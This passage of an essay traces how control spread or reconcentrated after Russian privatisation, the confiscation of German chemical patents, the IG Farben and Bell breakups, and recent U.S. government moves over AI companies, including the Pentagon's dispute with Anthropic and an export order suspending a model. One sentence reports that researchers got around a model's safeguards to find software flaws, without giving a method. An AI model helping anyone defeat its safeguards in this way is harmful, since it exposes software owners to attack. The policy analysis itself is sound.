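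The owners' political influence could matter more than their market shares. Guriev and Rachinsky note that most of the concentrated industries sold abroad, where they had to compete. The car industry instead got the government to restrict imports. The head of its largest company had served as first deputy prime minister in charge of economic policy. Russian cars cost $4,000 to $8,000, and the new import barriers in effect let their makers charge another $2,000 to $4,000 per car.

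### Was speed the mistake?

Supporters of fast privatisation argue that the alternative was theft rather than careful reform. Managers of state companies were already selling products cheaply to firms they owned and keeping the profit. The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010) argues that once privatisation was complete, ambitious entrepreneurs could remove bad managers through hostile takeovers. The article credits privatisation for Russia's 7 percent annual growth between 1999 and 2008, though rising oil prices and a much weaker rouble also helped.

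Some critics of rapid privatisation had once supported it. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had hoped that the profit motive would revive state companies, but *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) concludes that rapid mass privatisation is likely to produce massive self-dealing, in which managers and controlling shareholders enrich themselves at the company's expense, unless the country already has good ways to prevent it. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's government in 1992, later admitted in an interview in the University of Oregon's *Up for Debate* that the reformers had been naive.

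A simple example shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose a manager can take $100 from his company but loses $25 of it in hiding the theft. If the state owns the company, he gains $75. If he owns 20 percent, the theft lowers the value of his shares by $20, so he gains $55. If he owns 79 percent, the average stake of an oligarch who was a firm's largest owner, his shares lose $79 and he ends up $4 worse off.

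Ownership thus gives a manager a reason to stop stealing, as the reformers expected, but only once he owns most of the company. Until then, courts and regulators have to protect the other owners. This fits what happened at Yukos and Sibneft, where, Treisman writes, the new owners first squeezed out other shareholders, sometimes illegally, and then invested heavily. Between 1999 and 2003, oil output grew by 62 percent at the companies the oligarchs had bought and by 15 percent at three state-owned ones. But output also grew by 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, whose old managers had stayed, so replacing the managers may have mattered less than the reformers thought.

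Evidence from the rest of industry is weaker. Guriev and Rachinsky found that productivity in 2002 grew about 8 percentage points faster in firms owned by oligarchs than in firms with other private Russian owners. They found no significant difference in earlier years and warn that the oligarchs may have bought firms that were already likely to grow.

Poland took longer to privatise its large companies. It freed most prices in January 1990 but did not begin its mass privatisation, of 512 companies, until 1995, four years after it set up a securities regulator. It was the first post-communist country to regain its 1989 level of output, in about 1996. The Czech Republic distributed most of its shares through vouchers between 1992 and 1995 but had no independent securities regulator until 1998. Investment funds collected about 70 percent of the vouchers in the first round, and some of their managers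 stripped companies of their assets, which Czechs called tunnelling.

The Czech case suggests that fast privatisation without a regulator causes problems even in a country with little oil. It does not show that Russia could have copied Poland, because Polish companies were less tempting to steal from than Siberian oil fields, and the Polish state could better supervise the managers of the companies it still owned.

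*Privatization and State Capacity in Postcommunist Society* (King and Hamm, 2005) describes a similar disagreement about the whole region. Economists blamed the failures on too little liberal reform, while sociologists blamed too much. Some cross-country comparisons link mass privatisation to slower growth and weaker states. But a weak state may give companies away quickly because it cannot supervise them, in which case the weakness came first.

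### Who was in a position to gain

In both transfers, the people who gained most already had something that others could not get in time. The rulers of oil states held the offices that received the revenue. Russian factory directors had inside information and authority over their workers. The younger oligarchs had cash, and many had made their first money in the late 1980s by buying goods at low state prices and reselling them at higher ones. By 1992 most owned banks, trading companies or investment funds. A Russian with one voucher and no savings could own a small part of a company but had little chance of controlling one.

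The pattern has exceptions. The Western oil companies had money, expertise and better information than most governments, yet they lost their fields because they couldn't stop a state from seizing property on its own territory. In Russia, three outsiders borrowed $50,000 in 1992 to lease a juice production line. They built the food company Wimm-Bill-Dann and sold its shares in New York ten years later. Having an advantage at the time of the transfer also did not guarantee that the winners would keep their gains. Most Russians never accepted the new owners as legitimate, and in a July 2003 poll, 77 percent wanted the government to reconsider at least some of the privatisations.

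Guriev and Rachinsky explain that the oligarchs could protect their wealth by selling a large stake to a respected foreign company, because the state would find it harder to expropriate from such an owner. Selling early would bring a low price, but if they waited to improve the company first, the government might take it.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky waited too long to sell his oil company, Yukos. In 2003, he was discussing a sale to American oil companies and funding opposition parties. Police arrested him that October, and he spent ten years in prison. The authorities demanded billions of dollars in back taxes from Yukos, and in December 2004 the government auctioned its main production unit for $9.35 billion. An almost unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days.

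Roman Abramovich, the main owner of Sibneft, stayed on good terms with the Kremlin. In 2005, state-controlled Gazprom paid $13.1 billion for about 73 percent of the company. In both cases the state regained control of an oil company it had sold cheaply in the 1990s, but only Abramovich left with a fortune.

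## Forced sharing of patents and breakup of companies

Russia's reformers wanted millions of people to own the country's industry, but a few businessmen soon controlled much of it. Governments have also tried to spread control more directly, by making a company share its patents or by splitting it into competitors.

Economists often judge forced patent sharing and company breakups by how many new patents followed, but that number doesn't show who controls an industry. A monopolist's suppliers might produce twice as many inventions and still have only one customer. Determining whether control spread, and stayed spread, requires knowing who held market share and made the decisions ten or more years later.

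### Germany's chemical patents

Before the First World War, German firms dominated the American market for advanced chemicals. Between 1900 and 1910, they received 70 percent of U.S. patents on synthetic organic compounds, which include many dyes and drugs. In October 1917, Congress let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the armistice in November 1918, it ordered the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents.

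The government sold the chemical patents cheaply to the Chemical Foundation, a private body that officials had helped to set up. Licences were non-exclusive, and according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, any genuine American individual or company could get one on equal terms. The government sued to recover the patents in 1922, but the Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. By then, 326 firms had licences to 727 chemical patents.

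*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) tested whether the licences helped Americans invent things of their own. The Patent Office divided the relevant parts of chemistry into 7,248 narrow technical categories, and in 336 of them an American firm had licensed at least one enemy patent. The paper compared how American patenting changed after 1918 in those 336 and in the rest. Tariffs and better scientific education affected both groups, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the licences.

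The licensed categories gained about 0.15 extra American patents a year, an increase of about 24 percent over the average of 0.62. Moser and Voena put the overall effect at about 20 percent after trying other versions of the test. The gain was smallest, at 8 percent, when they counted only the main category of each patent. That gain could have been chance, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

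The war had also kept German competitors away for several years, which might have encouraged American inventors even without licences. French inventors had the same opportunity but could not get licences, and they did not patent more in the licensed categories.

### The years it took to learn

The increase in American patents became statistically significant only in 1927 and was largest after 1931. A patent is supposed to explain how an invention works, but German firms had left out important details. The chemical company BASF, for example, described the temperatures and pressures of its process for making ammonia but was vague about the catalysts. For a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent and failed. Du Pont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green.

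Having the equipment did not solve the problem either. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the patents and American equipment of the German company Bayer, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors. In 1923, Winthrop agreed to give Bayer half of its profits in return for technical help. Like Ukraine with its missiles, Winthrop held something that only the former controller knew how to operate.

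German inventors soon resumed patenting in the United States but did not regain their earlier dominance. In the licensed categories, they received 67 percent of all patents in 1911, 2 percent in 1919 and 37 percent in 1930. American producers had gained a lasting place in the industry.

Control spread unevenly among those producers. Du Pont had 234 licences, and each licence it held was associated with almost four times as many new Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields where it already expected to make progress. By the 1930s, Du Pont and a few other large companies made most American dyes. One of them, General Aniline, belonged to German interests through a Swiss company, and the U.S. government seized it in 1942.

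### Bell's patents in 1956

AT&T had kept its monopoly through a year of wartime government control. In 1949, the Justice Department filed a new antitrust lawsuit accusing AT&T's Bell System of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which Bell also owned, and the department wanted to separate Western Electric from Bell.

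The January 1956 settlement left Bell intact. It required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones, and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

To study how other inventors used Bell's patents, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how many later inventions built on them with how many built on similar patents from other companies, which had not become free. If the two groups had the same prospects before 1956, a gap that opened afterwards would show the effect of the free licences. An earlier version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimated that follow-on inventions increased by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies.

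The increase lasted, but it appeared only outside telecommunications. The transistor shows why the two markets might differ. Bell invented it, but the settlement barred the company from selling transistors to the general public. Makers of radios and computers needed them, and by the 1960s newer firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild were leading suppliers. A small company that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone switch had far fewer possible customers, because Bell's own companies ran most of the network and preferred Western Electric.

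In 1974, 18 years after the settlement, Western Electric still had 82 percent of the American telephone equipment market, and Bell had more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance service. So although the settlement had helped to spread control in semiconductors, an industry Bell could not enter, it had hardly reduced Bell's control of telephones.

### The breakup of IG Farben

Several German firms, including Bayer, BASF and Hoechst, merged in 1925 to form IG Farben, the largest chemical company in the world. It became essential to the German war economy. It built a factory at Auschwitz with slave labour from the camp, and one of its subsidiaries supplied the poison for the gas chambers. The Allies confiscated its property in 1945.

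The Western Allies disagreed about how to break up IG Farben. Müller explains in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* that the Americans wanted to divide it into many small companies, so that German business could not dominate the new democratic state. The British and French preferred larger ones. According to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*, German negotiators used the dispute to prolong the talks. By 1950, the Allies regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy and wanted a strong West German chemical industry, so they accepted the German plan for large successor companies almost intact.

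The Allies split IG Farben largely along the borders of the occupation zones. BASF had been in the French zone, Bayer in the British and Hoechst in the American. These three and about a dozen smaller businesses were mostly independent by early 1952. The Allies also gave each successor free licences to IG Farben's patents.

In *Competition and Innovation*, Poege (2022) used the zones to measure how the breakup affected patenting. He divided German chemistry into 135 fields and calculated the sum of companies' squared patent shares in each before the war, then repeated the calculation as if IG Farben's laboratories had already belonged to the companies that succeeded it. In indigo dyes, where IG Farben had 76 percent of the patents, the sum fell from 0.59 to 0.16. In drug development, where it had 15 percent, the sum fell only from 0.025 to 0.011.

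Fields where concentration fell a lot and fields where it fell only a little had followed similar trends before 1952 but diverged afterwards. A 0.02 drop in concentration was associated with a 77 percent rise in patenting, relative to fields where concentration had not changed. Some of the immediate increase came from weaker patents, perhaps because companies now facing competition claimed their ideas sooner, but average quality recovered within a few years.

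IG Farben might have invested most in the most promising fields, which would have grown quickly even without a breakup. To reduce this problem, Poege also compared fields only by how IG Farben's own patents were distributed among the successors or the occupation zones, a distribution nobody had planned with the zones in mind. Patenting still rose more in the fields that the breakup had divided more, by about 20 percent for a typical difference between fields. Poege also adjusted for bomb damage and the dismantling of factories, but no adjustment can fully separate one company's breakup from everything else that happened in Germany in those years.

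German firms outside IG Farben produced most of the increase. These firms did not receive the free licences shared among IG Farben's successors, so the licences cannot directly explain their gains. Poege thinks that the successors began to invent more and that other companies learned from their work.

### Who ran German chemistry afterwards

BASF, Bayer and Hoechst still led the West German chemical industry in the 1960s. They had begun to buy companies that had never belonged to IG Farben, but the 1952 structure stayed mostly unchanged until 1970. BASF and Bayer remain separate companies, while Hoechst disappeared in a series of mergers that began in the late 1990s.

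The three companies were not fully independent at first. Every IG Farben shareholder had received shares in each successor, so the same people owned all three and had little to gain from a price war. The companies' managers still treated each other as rivals to measure themselves against, and they did not fully rebuild the old cartel.

Many of those managers had worked for IG Farben. In 1956, Bayer made Fritz ter Meer chairman of its supervisory board, although a court at Nuremberg had convicted him of plunder and of using slave labour. The market stayed divided after the breakup, but the breakup did much less to achieve the Americans' goal of removing the people who had run IG Farben.

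### The breakup of the Bell System

The Justice Department filed another antitrust lawsuit against Bell in 1974. Bell was then the largest private employer in the United States, with one million workers. The department said Bell was using its local networks to exclude competitors, who could not reach customers without connecting to them. Bell had refused to connect other telephone makers and long-distance companies.

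AT&T agreed in January 1982 to a breakup that took effect on 1 January 1984. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks, while AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Laboratories. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. They could not manufacture equipment, so they had no factory of their own to favour when they bought switches.

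Bell's companies began buying equipment elsewhere almost immediately after the breakup. Western Electric supplied 92 percent of the equipment they bought in 1982, but only 58 percent in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The free patents of 1956 had not produced a comparable change in 18 years.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in closely related technologies where it had not. Patent numbers in the two groups had moved together throughout the 1970s. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicted, an increase of 19 percent (likely range 7 to 31 percent).

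Many people feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor and the solar cell. To estimate how many patents Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric in proportions that closely matched Bell's record up to 1981. Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, or 24 percent fewer. A similar calculation for heavily cited patents showed an increase of about 16 a year, so the loss seems to have been in less important work.

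The estimates for Bell are less certain than the overall result because they depend on a few companies being a good substitute for Bell. IBM, which makes up almost half of the imaginary company in the first calculation, had problems of its own. It had also faced an antitrust suit seeking its breakup, which the government dropped on the day it announced the settlement with AT&T.

### From eight companies to three

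In 1994, ten years after the breakup, all seven regional companies were still independent, and AT&T's share of the long-distance market had fallen below 60 percent. But the breakup had divided the local monopoly by region without ending it, so a household could still usually get local service from only one company.

In February 1996, Congress replaced the court's restrictions with a telecommunications law that let the regional companies offer long-distance service if they opened their local networks to competitors. Within three months, four of the seven had announced plans to merge with one another.

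| Company in 1984 | What happened to it | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Renamed itself SBC, then took the AT&T name in 2005 | AT&T |
| Pacific Telesis | SBC bought it in 1997 | AT&T |
| Ameritech | SBC bought it in 1999 | AT&T |
| AT&T | SBC bought it in 2005 | AT&T |
| BellSouth | The new AT&T bought it in 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Bought NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon in 2000 | Verizon |
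| NYNEX | Bell Atlantic bought it in 1997 | Verizon |
| US West | Qwest bought it in 2000, and CenturyLink bought Qwest in 2011 | Lumen |

The eight companies of 1984 are now three. The planners had made the seven regional companies roughly equal in size. If each original region counts as one-seventh of the network, the sum of squared shares was 7 × (1/7)² = 0.14 in 1984. AT&T now has four of these regions, Verizon two and Lumen one, which gives (4/7)² + (2/7)² + (1/7)² = 0.43. This ignores lines that the companies have since sold. AT&T alone now has a majority of the regions, which would have taken four regional companies in 1984.

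Customers nevertheless have more choice than they did under the old Bell System. Cable companies sell telephone and internet service over their own lines, and T-Mobile competes nationally with AT&T and Verizon for mobile customers. AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile's American business in 2011 but gave up after the Justice Department sued to stop it.

The breakup's separation of telephone companies from equipment makers has lasted, even though the regional companies merged. AT&T moved its equipment business and most of Bell Laboratories into a new company, Lucent, in 1996, and both now belong to the Finnish manufacturer Nokia. American telephone companies therefore still choose among outside suppliers, and that change had done the most to open the equipment market.

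Standard Oil followed a similar course over a longer period. After the U.S. government broke it up in 1911, patents in oil-related technologies rose by about 15 percent relative to those in other technologies, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer. Standard Oil's two largest successors, by then called Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

Japan's business groups came back together sooner. Before 1945, a few family-controlled groups called zaibatsu, such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, owned much of the country's heavy industry, trade and finance. The American occupation authorities dissolved the groups' holding companies, sold the families' shares and removed many senior executives. They also listed 325 large companies for possible breakup, but began dropping most of them in 1948 as Washington became more concerned with Japan's recovery. The Sling's *How the “Grandpa of the VC Industry”* blames General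 William Draper for undermining antitrust policy in both Japan and Germany. The large banks stayed whole, and after the occupation ended in 1952 they helped the old group members reconnect. The members bought shares in each other, and their presidents met regularly. Mitsubishi's trading company reunited in 1954, and its heavy-industry company, which the authorities had split into three, reunited in 1964. The founding families never regained control, so by the 1960s professional managers and banks made the decisions that the families once had.

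### Why companies merge and knowledge stays shared

Two separated companies can often earn more together than apart. Suppose each spends $30 million a year on a computer system that could serve both, and competition between them lowers each one's annual profit by $20 million. If they merged, their owners would gain $70 million a year, with $30 million coming from running one system instead of two and $40 million from charging customers higher prices.

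This incentive remains after a breakup, so someone has to keep resisting it. A regulator who approves one merger may also find the next one harder to refuse, because the remaining companies can argue they need to match their larger rival.

Patent licences create no similar pressure, because many firms can use the same knowledge at once. Knowledge is also hard to take back, as with an open-weight AI model. A court could have cancelled Du Pont's licences in 1926, but its chemists would still have known what they had learned. Patents lasted 17 years, so even the newest confiscated ones expired in the mid-1930s. After that, American firms no longer needed a licence, but their experience still set them apart from newcomers.

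But a licence covers only what its owner has already invented. Bell's free licences applied to patents it held in January 1956, and it could charge reasonable royalties for later ones. A monopolist that keeps its laboratories, factories and customers can therefore invent replacements for much of what it had to share.

The benefits also come faster if other companies already have the necessary skills. American chemical firms needed most of a decade to make good use of the German patents. In the Bell case, patenting began to rise by 1983, before the breakup had taken effect. Companies that had patented before produced 63 percent of that increase, and most of those companies had already worked in the same narrow field. They had been able to make telephone equipment but had lacked a way to sell it.

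The size of the companies created by a breakup affects whether they stay separate. Officials in the American zone of Germany first divided IG Farben's plants into small units, but by 1952 Hoechst had reunited most of them. The three large successors could each pay for their own laboratories and sell abroad, so they had less need to merge with one another.

Even a large company may not survive on its own if it depends on a competitor for something essential. After 1996, AT&T tried to win local customers by renting lines from the regional companies at regulated prices. In 2004, a federal court struck down important parts of the rules that had kept those prices low. AT&T stopped seeking new household customers that summer, and the following January it agreed to sell itself to SBC, one of the companies that owned the lines.

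## Governments taking control of AI companies

Patent licences and breakups change which companies control a technology. A government can also take control itself without owning a company outright. It can buy some of the shares, order the company to supply something, put conditions in a contract or block a product's release. Some researchers call a gradual build-up of such powers soft nationalisation.

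### What the government would hold

The table shows who would usually hold each element of control over an AI company. Exact terms could change any of the entries.

| Form of control | Title | Model weights | Computing power | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Government | Government | Government, or its suppliers | Government |
| Minority stake | Shareholders, including the government | Company | Company and its suppliers | Company's board |
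| Compulsory order | Company | Company, unless the order demands a copy | Company and its suppliers | Government, on whatever the order covers |
| Terms of a government contract | Company | Company, sometimes with a copy on government machines | Either side | Both, since either can refuse the contract |
| Conditions on release | Company | Company | Company and its suppliers | Company decides what to build, and the government can block its release |

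Even full nationalisation might not give a government everything it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on larger companies for their chips, so a state that took over either one would still have to rent chips or seize data centres. It would also need the staff to stay, as the Post Office needed the telephone companies' managers in 1918.

Nationalizing AI companies would also be expensive, because the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the two together would have cost about $1.8 trillion. A government that thought its survival depended on AI might still find the money. Otherwise, it could get much of the control it wanted through cheaper methods, several of which the United States tried in 2025 and 2026.

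### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

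In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders. Hegseth also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. Anthropic replied that the threats were contradictory, since they treated Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Hegseth chose the label, so the dispute never tested whether the Act could force a company to change how its model behaves.

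The Pentagon applied the "supply chain risk" label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One law is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had used that law unlawfully. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real reason to expect sabotage.

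The other law covers any person who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's use of this law. The court record described Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

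Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress had not meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing restrictions it had been honest about.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude. The judges delayed when it takes effect, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

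The Pentagon never gained control of Claude. Anthropic kept the weights and its restrictions, and the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic could refuse to take part in surveillance, but it couldn't prevent the surveillance if a competitor offered an equally good model without those restrictions.

### The order that switched off a model

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most capable AI models for up to a month before their release, but only if the developers agreed (Newsday, 2026). Companies did not have to share any information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

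Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a binding government order about a model it had just released in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners who defend computer systems. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

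The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known use of U.S. export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic stood to gain from this finding, but if it is correct, the order removed little that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

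Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

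The government kept one of Anthropic's commercial models off the market for almost three weeks without owning any shares, model weights or chips. It couldn't run or change the model without Anthropic's help, but it could give the company a reason to help. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government evaluators early access to important new models, computing power for their tests and staff to work alongside them.

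Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power. It wanted a law that let the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process based on technical evidence. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), OpenAI also pressed for a formal review process. Without one, a company can't know in advance what will get its model banned, and officials can treat similar companies differently.

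Blocking one model can also weaken the government's control. Axios reported that some of Fable 5's customers switched to cheaper Chinese models. American officials have less power over Chinese developers than over Anthropic.

### Shares in Intel and OpenAI

In August 2025, the U.S. government took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paying with grants it had already promised the company. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions, so officials gained little formal power over Intel, though taxpayers would share in any profits.

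OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that each leading American AI company, including his own, give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. It was not clear whether the other companies would agree. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own closer to half of each company.

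OpenAI's talks to give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake were still at an early stage in July 2026, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, notes that 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. That is about $125 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. If Anthropic had given 5 percent as well, the total would have been about $267 per person. The amounts would be ten times as large if the public owned half of each company.

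A 5 percent government stake in OpenAI would spread the gains from AI but give the government little control. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and the government could not outvote it with so few shares. Owning half of the shares could give the government much more power, depending on their voting rights.

Owning shares would also give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates. If approving a new model raised a company's value by $100 billion, a 5 percent stake would gain $5 billion and a 50 percent stake $50 billion. If officials blocked the model because they doubted its safety, the government would forgo that gain.

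### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord, a set of AI safety promises that no law required the companies to keep. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their AI systems from hacking or entering other computer systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

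Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reports to Trump and his chief of staff. In mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. The task force had 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

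On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and set deadlines for parts of the accord. By the end of the month, each company was to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would monitor its models. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The White House said the companies would also "aim to" have independent board members review their compliance by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

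| Measure | Legal force | What the government can do if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label | Binding on the Pentagon and its contractors, subject to appeal | Exclude the company from military work |
| Export controls of June 2026 | Binding until the government lifted them | Prosecute or fine the company |
| Testing under the June executive order | Voluntary | Nothing under the order itself |
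| White House Accord and its deadlines | Voluntary | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Stake in Intel | Binding contract | Enforce the contract in court |
| Stake in OpenAI | Proposal only | Nothing |

The two voluntary measures do not give the government the power to stop a dangerous project. An outside auditor could find and report a problem, but the company, which chooses and pays the auditor, would still decide what to do about it.

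In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has binding powers. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the task force, later vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Public criticism can add pressure. Trump publicly attacked Intel's chief executive but supported the company after the government took its stake, according to The Irish Times.

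Informal pressure is quick, and officials can adapt it to a technology that changes every few months. But it leaves no formal decision for a court to review, and the public may never learn what a company agreed to.

### One state project or three regulated companies

Suppose three companies each have a third of the computing power used to develop the most advanced AI, and each has a chief executive who decides alone. The government could merge them into one state project, run by a commission of five that decides by majority vote and needs the president's approval to release a model. Or it could leave the companies separate but require them to get approval from a regulator, also a commission of five that decides by majority vote.

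| | Three unregulated companies | One state project | Three regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with their own models | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of squared shares of computing power | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Fewest people who can release a model | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, if the president controls the commission | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fewest people who can use a model internally | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, if the president controls the commission | 1 | 1 | 1 |

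Both the merger and the regulator raise the number of people who must agree to a release from one to four. Three commissioners must agree in each case, along with the president in the merged state project or a chief executive under the regulator. By the usual measures of concentration between organisations, however, the merger creates a monopoly and the regulator changes nothing.

If the president can dismiss commissioners who disagree with him, a state project gives him more control over releasing models than regulation does. The commissioners no longer count as independent, so he can release the state project's models alone, but he still needs one chief executive's consent to release a regulated company's model. That is a weak check if he can put pressure on all three chief executives, since he needs only one of them to give in.

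If the regulator reviews only releases, regulated companies have weaker checks on internal use than the state project, because a chief executive could still use an unreleased model to gain political or financial power. I assume here that the state project's rules require the same four people to approve internal use, which a real project might not do. A regulator could add a similar check by inspecting the companies' computers and requiring its approval for internal uses.

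A regulator could also concentrate the market without merging any companies. If it approved only one of the three companies' models, that company would have all the public business, and the sum of squared market shares would rise from 0.33 to 1. The other two companies would still exist at first, but they could run out of money.

Having separate companies also gives staff other places to work, as OpenAI's employees had in 2023. Researchers who objected to a single national project could resign, but no other employer in the country would do the same work.

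### Democratic mandate and political abuse

Supporters of public control argue that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. Voters can remove a president who misuses a powerful technology, and Congress can investigate him. A chief executive answers mainly to directors and shareholders, who may profit from the misuse.

Another reason for a government to take control of an AI company is to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing its model weights. Governments have more experience than companies in protecting secrets. Public ownership could also give everyone a share of the profits if AI took over much of the work that people now do for pay.

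Opponents of government control worry about how officials would use the power. Adam Thierer, a free-market technology policy analyst, warns against politicised control of AI. Lin's ruling gives this concern some support, because she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company's managers could hardly have refused the Pentagon's terms.

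Supporters of public control can draw the opposite lesson from the same dispute, in which a private company tried to limit what an elected government could lawfully do with a military tool. People who trust courts and elections to stop illegal surveillance may not want a company to set such limits. People who think these safeguards are weak, or that the law itself allows too much surveillance, have more reason to want companies to be able to refuse.

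The history of the atomic bomb shows that public ownership does not guarantee public oversight. Only a few members of Congress knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and officials kept the size of the stockpile from Congress even after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

### Would one Western project be safer?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, examined whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They considered how this would affect the race with China, the security of the AI models' weights and the concentration of power.

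A single project could pool chips and stop Western companies from racing each other. If that gave it a long lead over China, it could spend more time on safety. But a large national project might also alarm the Chinese government and make it invest more, so the net effect on the race is unclear.

The effect on security is uncertain. A single project would have fewer sites to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so rival states might try harder to break in.

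Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because no other Western project could compete with the merged one or expose its abuses. They tentatively conclude that centralising development would be a mistake. Their conclusion would be weaker if having several projects made model weights much easier to steal, since a thief could also use them to seize power.

### A company that the whole world could own

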